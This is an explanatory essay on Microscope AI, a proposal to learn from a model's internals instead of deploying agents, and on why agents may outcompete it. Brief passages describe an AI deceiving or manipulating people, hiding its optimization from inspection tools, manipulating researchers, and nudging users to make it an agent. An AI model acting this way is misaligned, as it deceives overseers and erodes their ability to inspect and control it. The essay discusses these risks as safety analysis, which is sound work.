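# Microscope AI and the Competitive Pressure to Build AI Agents

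## What is Microscope AI, and what must it compete with?

Microscope AI is a proposal for getting useful knowledge out of advanced AI systems without letting them take actions such as sending emails, placing orders or steering machines. Developers would train a neural network to predict a large body of data. Researchers would then look inside the network to find out what it had learned, and people would use those findings to make their own decisions.

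The proposal comes from AI safety, a field that tries to prevent serious harm from powerful AI systems. Much of the concern in the field is about agents, systems that choose and carry out actions towards a goal, often over many steps. An agent with a badly chosen goal can do damage directly, and people may not notice in time to stop it. Microscope AI avoids that danger by not using agents. The main objection is that developers who give up agents may lose to competitors who build them.

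The idea reached a wider audience in November 2019, when the safety researcher Evan Hubinger published *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* on the AI Alignment Forum. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do.) At the time, Olah led a team at OpenAI working on interpretability, which examines a neural network's internals to find out what it has learned and how it computes. Hubinger warned that the post was his interpretation of Olah's beliefs, but Olah called it "pretty accurate" in the comments. Olah gave much of the credit to others, saying that Nick Cammarata had coined the term and that Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea.

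### From a trained model to human knowledge

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, Carter and Nielsen (2017) argued that interfaces to the representations inside machine learning models could give people new tools for reasoning. Their main example, a tool for designing fonts, is small enough to follow from start to finish.

The tool runs on a network trained on more than 50,000 fonts. A 64-by-64-pixel image of one letter takes 4,096 numbers to describe. The network must reproduce the image from only 40 numbers, so it can succeed only by finding regularities that fonts share. To find out what the network has learned about boldness, a user collects some bold fonts and some ordinary ones, averages the 40 numbers for each group, and subtracts the ordinary average from the bold one. The result is a direction in the network's internal space. Adding a little of it to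 the numbers for any other font makes that font bolder.

When the network makes a capital A bolder, it moves the crossbar down and thickens the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones. This keeps the hole at the top of the letter open, whereas a crude program that simply thickened every stroke would soon fill it in. Professional type designers often do the same as the network, because it makes the letter easier to read. The network learned this rule from examples without anyone programming it, and the interface showed it to people who might never have thought of it.

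Microscope AI would do this with more important subjects than fonts. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a procedure in which developers first train a predictive model on data they want to understand, such as text with the next word hidden or medical records with a measurement missing. During training, they use interpretability tools to verify that the model isn't performing any optimization, which here means searching for whatever option best serves some goal. Researchers then use the same tools to work out what the model has learned about the data, and that understanding guides human decisions.

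*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, lists several existing examples of "microscope AI." In one, Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a network on defendants' mugshots and judges' decisions, and used it to show how facial features affect those decisions. In another, Cooper and colleagues analyzed a network trained on images of immune cells and found previously unknown features of the cells' shape that predict which proteins the cells express.

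In a recent, more automated example, *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies sparse autoencoders to large models trained on several types of clinical data. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features, with only a few active at a time. The system interprets those features as coded clinical concepts and then evaluates how useful they are for scientific discovery.

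Getting from a feature to a fact about the world is harder than these descriptions suggest. Olah had compared a neural network to a telescope, where one learns something about the instrument but "the really remarkable thing is what one learns about the stars." Olah even held that understanding a model must imply understanding its data. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) objects that interpretability explains the model, not the world, and that nothing in ordinary training forces the two to match.

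An example from Carter and Nielsen shows how a model can reflect its training data accurately but mislead people about the world. In some models of human faces, the direction that adds a smile also makes the face look more feminine, because more of the women than the men in the training photographs were smiling. Someone who reads that model correctly learns about the photographs but, without further checks, would draw a false conclusion about smiling. Olah's claim holds if "the data" means only the training data. But people who want to act on what they find need more than that, so they have to treat each finding as a hypothesis and test it, which takes time and money.

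### Microscope, oracle, tool and agent

Microscope AI is one of several proposals for using AI without giving it control. The proposals differ in what people get from the system and in who acts.

| System | What people get from it | Who acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope | Knowledge found by inspecting the model's internals | People | An interface to the linguistic knowledge inside Google Translate |
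| Oracle | Answers to questions | People | A program that only answers questions |
| Tool | Information or recommendations | People | Google Maps |
| Agent | Completed actions | The system | A self-driving car |

The Google Maps example comes from Holden Karnofsky's 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group focused on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Google Maps scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

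Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by their instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given a set of data. The tool then presents the calculation to a person in a readable form, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers can choose to build the tool wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it. He also distinguished tools from oracles. He complained that writers on oracles tended to imagine either an agent locked in a box or an agent carefully built to want to answer helpfully, whereas a tool such as Google Maps doesn't want anything.

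Hubinger's 2019 post uses "oracle" and "tool" more loosely, for any system designed to output useful information, and contrasts the microscope with both. Olah uses Google Translate as an example. Used normally, it is a tool that takes in a sentence and outputs a translation. To translate well, the network must have learned a great deal about how languages work, but that knowledge appears only indirectly in its translations. A microscope would be an interface that let people directly study all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the network, even if they had nothing to translate.

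### Why a microscope might be safer

People make the decisions with both microscope AI and a tool, so it may not be obvious why microscope AI should be safer. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, gave the clearest answer in a comment on the 2019 post. In his view, the important feature is that microscope AI does not model the downstream consequences of its outputs. A system has to predict how people will react to a message in order to choose one that manipulates them, so a system that makes no such predictions can't deceive anyone deliberately.

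Agents can't have this feature because, as Byrnes pointed out, a robot can't vacuum a floor without modeling what its motor commands will do. Oracles could have it or lack it, depending on their design. Tools are somewhat suspect too, because a tool has to compose something for a person to read. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2016) relays Stuart Armstrong's warning that a tool's summary might leave out an important drawback of the plan it recommends, or present the plan in the most attractive light. With a microscope, people choose where to look, and the model composes no summary for them.

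The argument depends on how the model was trained. In the comments, Olah agreed that systems trained by reinforcement learning (in which a system tries actions and training adjusts it according to the reward they bring) are generally more dangerous than models trained on fixed data, because they raise a much wider range of accident concerns. That is a reason to build microscopes out of predictive models. Byrnes thought it an open question whether any training procedure that produces an intelligent model of the world is safe. He half-jokingly suggested training the model on a computer buried in a bunker, then cutting the power and digging it out for inspection.

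Hubinger raises a more technical difficulty. The procedure requires a model that predicts without optimizing, and it isn't clear that this is possible. To answer the question "What is the best action for this person to take in this situation?", a model of the world probably has to run some kind of search for the best action, which is optimization. Developers would have to rule out such questions, find a way to estimate the answers without a search, or show that the search is harmless. Even if prediction and optimization can be separated in theory, developers' tools would have to detect optimization before the model became capable of hiding it. Byrnes explains why a working microscope would be safe, but not how developers could be sure they had one.

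### Two kinds of competitiveness

Safety alone doesn't make a proposal worth adopting. Hubinger notes that doing nothing carries no direct risk of catastrophe, but it leaves the world as exposed to everyone else's AI as before. He therefore judges each of the 11 proposals on both safety and competitiveness, and divides competitiveness into two parts.

Training competitiveness depends on whether a team, or a group of teams, with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness depends on whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) keeps this division but calls the first part "implementation competitiveness."

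A system can meet one of these requirements and fail the other. It might be cheap to train but useless, or extremely useful but so slow to build that a rival finishes first. Developers pay for training once per model, whereas a system that performs worse than its rivals is at a disadvantage every time someone uses it.

Hubinger thought that training powerful predictors for Microscope AI would likely be competitive, judging by the success of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards. He didn't know how hard it would be to extract what the predictors had learned, which would depend heavily on the quality of the available interpretability tools.

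The early signs for extracting knowledge from a model's internals were discouraging. In a later review of the 2019 post, Daniel Filan proposed the board game Go as a test. Go programs stronger than the best humans had been freely available for a couple of years, and players had changed their views about which moves were good by studying the programs' output. Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that anyone had gained by looking at the programs' internals, although he couldn't tell whether this was for lack of trying.

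Despite the successes with judges and immune cells by 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* still described Microscope AI as out of reach for most scientists. To use it, a team needs to know machine learning, interpretability and its own subject well enough to recognize an important new pattern, and few teams know all three. Automated systems such as the one Holland and colleagues built might reduce the expertise needed. But they don't yet show what resources it would take to extract most of what a large model knows, which is what matters here.

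Hubinger calls performance "perhaps the biggest question mark" over the proposal. Microscope AI only gives people better understanding, so it can compete with agents only for work where that understanding is enough. It is unlikely to help with tasks that need very fine motor control, and it doesn't help when there are so many small decisions that paying a person to make each one would cost too much. Hubinger is more hopeful about using it for a small number of important decisions.

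The alignment tax is safety researchers' term for the money, time or capability a developer gives up by choosing a safer system over the best unsafe one. For Microscope AI, the tax would include the money and time needed to extract knowledge from the model, and the value of everything an agent could have done instead.

The worry that competition would push developers to build agents is older than the Microscope AI proposal. In 2012 Karnofsky responded to people who expected AI teams to build agents to gain power quickly and outrace one another. He argued that anyone reckless enough to do so would be unlikely to apply a theory of safe agents either, and that the right response was security measures to prevent the launch. His argument was about what safety researchers should work on, and it did not remove the competitive pressure. Four years later Gwern argued that this pressure was stronger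 than people had supposed, because agents would be better at thinking as well as at acting.

According to Hubinger's 2019 post, Olah cited Gwern's essay and mostly agreed that agents would be more competitive, at least by default. But he complained that the safety community seemed to have simply accepted that someone must build agents, and he insisted that no universal law required it. He listed four ways interpretability could make AI safer, in order of importance, and put microscopes last. He thought they were unlikely to be competitive and was mostly betting on the other three.

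## Why would agents beat systems that only inform people?

Gwern gives two reasons to expect agents to win. The economic argument is that customers want results, which come slowly when a system must wait for people to act on its advice. The intelligence argument is that acting helps a system learn, so an agent will eventually understand the world better than a system that only informs people. If only the economic argument is right, Microscope AI could still be the best source of knowledge, and would lose only work where speed or cost matters most. If the intelligence argument is right as well, developers who give up agents will also end up with worse knowledge.

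### The cost of waiting for people

People rarely want information for its own sake. As *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out, someone who asks Google Maps for a route wants to be at the destination, and an investor who asks for stock tips wants to make money.

One of Gwern's commercial examples is YouTube, whose recommendation system used to predict which video a viewer would watch next. Engineers then switched to a reinforcement learning method that also accounts for how each recommendation affects what the viewer does later. The work's lead author called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. Byrnes thought a microscope would be safe because it doesn't model the consequences of its outputs. YouTube's gain came from taking such consequences into account, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that safe systems will also sell.

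Speed is the other half of the economic argument. Many safety proposals keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve a step before it takes effect. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much this can cost. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. However large s gets, the result can't exceed 1/(1 − p). Gwern imagines a high-frequency trading system in which human oversight takes up half the time of each decision. No improvement to the algorithm can ever make that system more than twice as fast.

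Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 60 are analysis and 40 are human judgment. A tool that makes the analysis 100 times faster would cut the total to about 41 hours, while an agent that does everything 20 times faster would finish in 5.

| | Analysis | Judgment | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 60 hours | 40 hours | 100 hours | 1 |
| People with a tool | 0.6 hours | 40 hours | 40.6 hours | About 2.5 |
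| Agent | 3 hours | 2 hours | 5 hours | 20 |

The agent wins easily, even though its analysis is five times slower than the tool's. To keep up, the people using the tool would have to make their judgments in 4.4 hours instead of 40. Gwern concludes that as AI improves, replacing the person can be worthwhile even if the replacement is worse in many other respects.

A microscope might do worse than the tool in this example, because it gives people knowledge and leaves the analysis to them. But people can reuse what they learn. If researchers spend 500 hours inspecting a model and find a rule that helps with 1,000 projects, the inspection adds only half an hour to each. The 40 hours of judgment are the bigger problem, because people have to spend them on every project.

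The example also assumes that the agent's judgment is good enough and that finishing first matters. A company deciding where to build a factory can wait 40 hours, unlike a trading firm. Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the competitive pressure to remain.

The history of "advanced chess," in which people play with the help of computers, shows how the human contribution can shrink. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Through the late 1990s and early 2000s, players who weren't grandmasters began leaving most of the play to the program, and greatly improved its play by choosing among its suggested moves. From around 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because the humans on the opposing team made mistakes, some as trivial as a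 misclick. People now contribute mostly by preparing opening moves before the game. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it probably suits computers better than most jobs do, and the same change could take much longer elsewhere.

### Acting as a way of learning

A predictive model learns from whatever data its developers give it. Gwern argues that a system does better if it can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to compute.

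Choosing the data is called active learning. Suppose a machine fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a system has to find that limit to within about one degree. If it sees test results at random temperatures, it will need roughly 1,000 before two fall close enough on either side of the limit. If it can choose the temperatures, it can test at 500 degrees, then at 250 or 750, and keep halving the range, so it needs only ten tests. Gwern cites a theoretical result of this kind for a toy problem, where choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

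Choosing how long to compute helps for a similar reason. Some networks control how many steps they take on a problem, and their developers add a small penalty for each step so that the networks stop once the answer is good enough. More of the computing then goes to hard problems.

The best-known example of learning by acting is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. Its developers first trained it to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself and learning from the results, which let it explore positions that never came up in the human games. Gwern adds that Go programs trained only on human games can respond badly to very poor strategies, because no human plays them and the records don't show how to answer them.

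Gwern's essay also gives what it calls a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can always choose only to communicate, and it can do better when other actions help. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration. Even then, the argument compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. A developer with a fixed budget might still get a better tool than agent, since Gwern acknowledges that training agents is harder and can take much more computing power. An agent that can decline to act also may not do so when its developers want it to.

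Much of Gwern's evidence concerns choices that have little to do with agency in the ordinary sense. Gwern counts attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a network gives each part of its input, as a kind of action. But language models that only predict the next word use attention too. Developers can also use automated search to choose training examples or a network's design and still get a model that only predicts. Microscope AI can have all these advantages. It misses out only on data that a system has to act outside itself to get, as AlphaGo did by playing and a robot does by trying to grip things. People could run experiments to collect such data, but then the process would depend on them again.

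### Inspecting a model trained as an agent

Commenters on *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* suggested a way around this problem. A system trained by reinforcement learning needs to be an agent only during training. Afterward, its developers could disconnect it from everything it might control and study its internals, as they would with any other microscope AI. Researchers have since done something similar with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, and taught some of its chess concepts to grandmasters.

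This would recover the learning advantage but give up the safer training that Olah relied on. A capable agent would probably also fail Hubinger's check for optimization. The developers would then be studying a system that may have goals and may be able to predict how people will react to what they find. One commenter worried that a powerful enough system could manipulate researchers through its learned parameters, even on an isolated computer.

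Training is also easier to contain in games than in most other subjects. AlphaGo could play millions of games without affecting anyone, because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. No one can simulate a human body or an economy that well. An agent that learned medicine by experimenting would have to direct real experiments, so it would be acting in the world before anyone inspected it. Training an agent in containment and then inspecting it is therefore most attractive for games, mathematics and other subjects with good simulators or automatic checks.

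Predictive training isn't perfectly safe either. Gwern initially thought the danger of tools developing agent-like planning was mostly theoretical, but changed his mind after seeing how well GPT-3, a 2020 language model, could imitate agents. It had learned to do this purely by predicting text.

In *Tools want to become agents*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong makes a separate argument that the best plan for almost any goal would make full use of the AI itself, so a smart tool asked for a plan would tend to recommend, openly or in effect, that people turn it into an agent. A microscope avoids this as long as people use it to learn facts and make their own plans.

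### Two replies to Gwern

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that there is no compelling practical reason to build a general, self-improving agent. People value AI for particular services, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and no single service needs every ability. If developers automate the work of creating new services, they can add whatever services they need, and the collection becomes as capable as a general agent.

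In Drexler's account of engineering design, one component would turn a client's wishes into technical specifications, and others would generate designs, simulate them and score them. People would oversee the process, and Drexler considers this oversight useful because it identifies what they want. If most of the 40 hours of judgment in the earlier Amdahl's law example went into working out what the client wanted, an agent couldn't just skip those hours. Drexler accepts that competition will push people to hand over decisions that depend on speed, such as financial trades. But he thinks they can keep the strategic ones, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.

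Drexler's argument against building a single agent that can do everything supports Microscope AI less than it first appears, because his services include agents for particular tasks, such as self-driving cars. A developer who gave up agents altogether would still lose many of the markets he describes. Large language models have also made general agents easier to build than Drexler's argument suggests. A single model can now translate, write code and hold a conversation, and developers can make it an agent by giving it access to other software.

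In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) answers the intelligence argument more directly. Barak is much weaker than a champion weightlifter, but Barak with a forklift is stronger. He suggests thinking of language models as similarly adding intelligence to whoever uses them, whether a person or an AI agent. In the comments, he estimates that 99.9% of the computing power behind such a model goes into predicting text, with only a thin layer of further training to make it a chatbot or an agent. He gives a practical reason, which is that a model can't go through trillions of training steps if it has to act and wait for a reward at each one. Barak doesn't dispute that agents would be useful, or claim that tools could bring the same economic benefits.

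Reinforcement learning has become much more important since then. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning had raised a pretrained model's score on the AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71%. In July 2025 xAI said it had used reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining for its Grok 4 model. Barak's 99.9% figure can't be right for a model trained that way, and DeepSeek's result suggests that acting can add a lot of ability.

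Both companies still started with a model trained to predict text. That fits the views of Barak and of Gwern, whose essay calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch." For Microscope AI, it matters which kind of knowledge comes from which kind of training. Facts about proteins or languages are in the data, so a predictive model could learn them without acting. If reinforcement learning mostly teaches models to use such facts, Microscope AI loses little by doing without it, but it loses much more where reinforcement learning leads to new discoveries, as self-play did in Go.

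### Agents in commercial use

By 2025 the leading AI companies were openly trying to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, a website that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, collects some of their statements. In January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft built its developer conference around the "age of AI agents," and Google announced agents that could watch a person do a task once and then plan similar tasks. The page attributes this push to user demand and investor enthusiasm, which fits Gwern's economic argument. The announcements are evidence of what the companies hoped to sell, but weaker evidence of how well the agents worked.

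Software development gives some firmer numbers. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, though engineers still had to approve it. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of their code in 2025. Neither number measures the use of agents specifically, because AI-generated code also includes suggested lines that a programmer accepts.

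According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but the laboratory had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Amdahl's law offers one possible explanation, since faster coding saves little time if people remain the slowest part of the process. The 88% figure suggests that agents have not yet replaced people in this work, but if people are the bottleneck, a company has a reason to want agents that can.

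The following month, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. His remark is compatible with the 88% figure, since AI can help in this way while people still direct the work, but it is harder to reconcile with the absence of a significant speed-up.

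### Do people improve an AI's decisions?

Keeping a human in the loop might be worth the delay if people improved the decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations to compare experiments with different scoring systems. On average, teams of people and AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

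The outcome depended heavily on which of the two was better. When people were better than the AI, the team outperformed both, by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, adding people made the result 0.54 worse than leaving the AI alone. One set of experiments found both patterns with similar AI accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
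| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it don't. If so, keeping a person in charge will reduce accuracy in more kinds of work as AI overtakes people, as it recently has in parts of mathematics.

Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Teams of people and AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of the two working alone. The second number is less certain because it rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, and results varied widely between experiments. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work. Teams tended to do better when people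 and AI handled different parts of a task, which is closer to Drexler's proposal than to having a person approve every answer.

Medical diagnosis provides a contrary example. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic case descriptions. Groups that included both people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because people and AI made different kinds of errors, which tended to cancel out. This is a good reason to get a human opinion as well as an AI's, but it is less clearly a reason to give one person the final say, as more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis did.

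These experiments test tools more directly than they test microscopes. In most of them, people received an answer from the AI and decided whether to use it, whereas Microscope AI is supposed to improve people's own understanding first. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of earlier experiments, suggests that this difference could matter. Human–AI teams tended to outperform both people alone and AI alone when participants received explanations and found out whether their decisions had been right. When participants received explanations without that feedback, teams tended to do worse than the better of the two.

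## Can people learn what models know fast enough?

Even if understanding helps people make better decisions with AI, Microscope AI still has to supply that understanding. Researchers have to find the knowledge inside the model, put it into human terms, and teach it to the people who will use it. Any of these steps can fail. Tools may miss a useful pattern in the model, nobody may be able to name a pattern the tools do find, and experts may study a new idea carefully and still be unable to apply it.

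### Do concepts get clearer as models improve?

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes Olah's conjecture about how readable models will be as they get stronger. Very simple models are easy to read. A linear regression, for example, is little more than a list of numbers showing how much each input counts. Somewhat larger models are messier because, Olah thinks, they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations. With still more capacity, the concepts become crisper. Olah had found InceptionV1, an image recognition network, easier to interpret than AlexNet, a less advanced one. He expected the trend to continue up to about human level, after which concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

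This would be a problem for Microscope AI, because the models containing the most new knowledge would be the hardest to learn from. Hubinger was more optimistic. He thought the decline might only reflect the limits of people inspecting models without help, and that a person with AI assistance might keep up.

Chess is a good place to look for alien concepts, because programs have been stronger than people for decades. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) examines a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect six ideas that chess players use, such as control of the center, from the network's internal activity. In the early layers, the classifiers were right up to 85% of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to between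 50% and 65%, which isn't much better than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

The researchers conclude that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking. This fits Olah's conjecture but is only indirect evidence for it, because they compared layers within one network rather than weaker networks with stronger ones. The drop also has a simpler possible explanation. The last layers have to produce a move, and by then the network may have already used an idea such as center control and no longer need to represent it.

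The same classifiers did worse on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Their accuracy at recognizing a well-placed knight fell from about 84% to 72%. A concept that looks human in familiar positions may therefore partly reflect memorization of those positions. If so, giving it a human name would overstate what the model has learned.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

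The most complete test of all three steps also comes from chess. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) had found that many human chess concepts emerge in AlphaZero during training, although it never saw a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) then looked for concepts that people didn't have.

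AlphaZero picks a move by exploring possible continuations and estimating how good each one is. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with others it had rated lower. At each step t, they recorded the network's internal activity as a list of numbers, z. They then looked for a direction v in the network's internal space such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ comes from the preferred continuation and z⁻ from a worse one. Many directions can satisfy this condition. The researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, ignoring signs, which tends to set most entries to zero and leave a simpler concept. The result represents something that AlphaZero's preferred plan has more of than the alternatives. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

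This method produces many candidate concepts, most of them useless. To test whether a concept was teachable, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished version in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. The same early version improved much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

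The researchers then tested for novelty. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the network's activity during AlphaZero's own games than from its activity during human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so only about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both tests.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each player worked on a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new ones based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

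| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Additional puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 1 |

All four players improved, the first from 0% to 42%, but together they solved only 11 more puzzles than before. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and say a larger study is needed.

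The article describes no control group, such as grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, although the researchers did make that comparison with the early version of AlphaZero. They acknowledge that the players may have just learned to look for stranger moves, but think this is less likely with players who already do so routinely. Without a control group, it is hard to know how much inspecting AlphaZero's internals added. Chess players have long learned from programs by studying their moves, and the grandmasters did the same, except that the researchers used the inspection to choose which moves they saw.

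The researchers mostly taught the concepts by example instead of putting them into human terms. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop farther forward, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and still have the better position. Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different, and the researchers concede that it isn't clear exactly what the two have in common. Their method relied on some of the best players in the world to spot the pattern for themselves.

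### Finding signs of disease

Medicine is a better test than games of whether Microscope AI could be useful, because it involves knowledge about the world. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried to learn from Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human DNA sequences and the chemical marks on them. Its developer, Prima Mente, had used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from loose fragments of DNA in blood. The training data for this task came from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease.

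Goodfire's researchers used sparse autoencoders to trace which of the model's internal features contributed most to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine closely tracked the length of the DNA fragments. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had linked Alzheimer's to chemical marks on DNA and not to fragment length.

They then tried to do without the large model. They computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome and kept the 11 most consistently useful of the resulting 2,478 measurements. A simple statistical formula using those 11 had an AUROC of 0.78 on 25 people from a separate study. AUROC is the probability that a test scores a randomly chosen patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy person, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect test gets 1.

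That result is very uncertain because it comes from only 25 people. Its 95% interval runs from 0.56, barely better than guessing, to 0.95, which would be excellent. Formulas based on chemical marks or on the cells the DNA came from scored about 0.55, but their intervals overlap with the first. Combining all three kinds of measurement gave 0.84. The combined formula did no better than guessing on Parkinson's disease, which suggests it wasn't detecting brain disease in general.

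The researchers add that interpretability can show what drives a prediction but not whether that factor reflects the biology of the disease. Sample collection or processing might explain the differences in fragment length. *From Observation to Insight* makes the same objection. Goodfire presents the method as a way to decide which hypotheses to test first, which is a more modest claim than having discovered a cause of Alzheimer's.

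Holland and colleagues worked on a much larger scale with Glyph, using abdominal CT scans, radiologists' reports and laboratory results from 41,628 patients. Sparse autoencoders extracted 4,285 features from models of these data. The researchers then tested each feature against 141 diagnoses that patients received one to four years after a scan, which made 604,185 possible associations. At the usual 5% threshold, about 30,000 of these would look significant by chance, so the researchers set a far stricter one, which left 4,463 associations involving 397 features.

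Most of the associations also appeared in patients whose data had not been used to find them. About 69% appeared in a separate group from the original site, 74% at a second site, and 55% of those the researchers could test at a third site, in another state. But many had an indirect explanation. For instance, fluid in the abdomen can seem to predict liver cancer because scarring of the liver causes both. After the researchers adjusted for other features and for basic facts such as age and smoking, only 27% of the associations remained at the original site.

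The features did add to existing medical knowledge. The researchers built prediction formulas for 21 diagnoses from markers in the medical literature, then added the ten best Glyph features for each diagnosis. Average AUROC rose from 0.749 to 0.774. The gains were larger for infections and blood disorders, but predictions for dementia did not improve.

Two of the features show that some are much easier to put into human terms than others. One predicted sepsis and pneumonia, although radiologists hadn't consistently mentioned the pattern in their reports. When people looked at the scans, they saw severely swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel, which fits earlier evidence linking bowel obstruction to infection. The other feature, which the researchers call I87, was associated with 96 of the 141 diagnoses, more than any other feature, and more than half of those associations remained after adjustment.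 I87 has something to do with the liver and gallbladder, but nobody has worked out what it means.

I87 could be an alien concept of the kind Olah predicted. It could also be a mixture of several ordinary ones, since some Glyph features seemed to combine distinct findings. Either way, a hospital could use it to flag at-risk patients without understanding it. Doctors would have more trouble deciding what to do for those patients, because a risk score doesn't show which part of the risk they can treat.

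### Is there too much to understand?

Skeptics of Microscope AI doubt that people will learn much from such findings. They argue that a useful network will always contain more than anyone understands, and that the parts people leave out may be what makes it so good. They also question how much is left to discover inside a network. If someone has already written a fact down, a search engine can find it. If nobody has collected the relevant data, the model can't have learned it either, and someone will have to run experiments. That leaves patterns spread across the data that no one has noticed, and learning these from the inside of a network would be even harder than learning a difficult subject from a textbook.

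The medical studies give examples of this last category. No single patient's record shows that I87 matters, and no doctor set Pleiades up to use fragment length. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* makes a similar case for looking inside neural networks, which can find complex patterns in huge datasets without human guidance. This ability had little scientific value while no one could see what the patterns were, but the review predicts deeper insights in more fields as the methods improve.

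A model's size is a problem only if people need to understand all of it. Olah thought a full translation of a network into readable code might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. No one understands all of Linux, but thousands of programmers maintain it because each understands a part. People can also discard most of a model. Goodfire's researchers got 11 measurements from a model with 7 billion parameters, and a doctor could learn what those measurements are in an afternoon.

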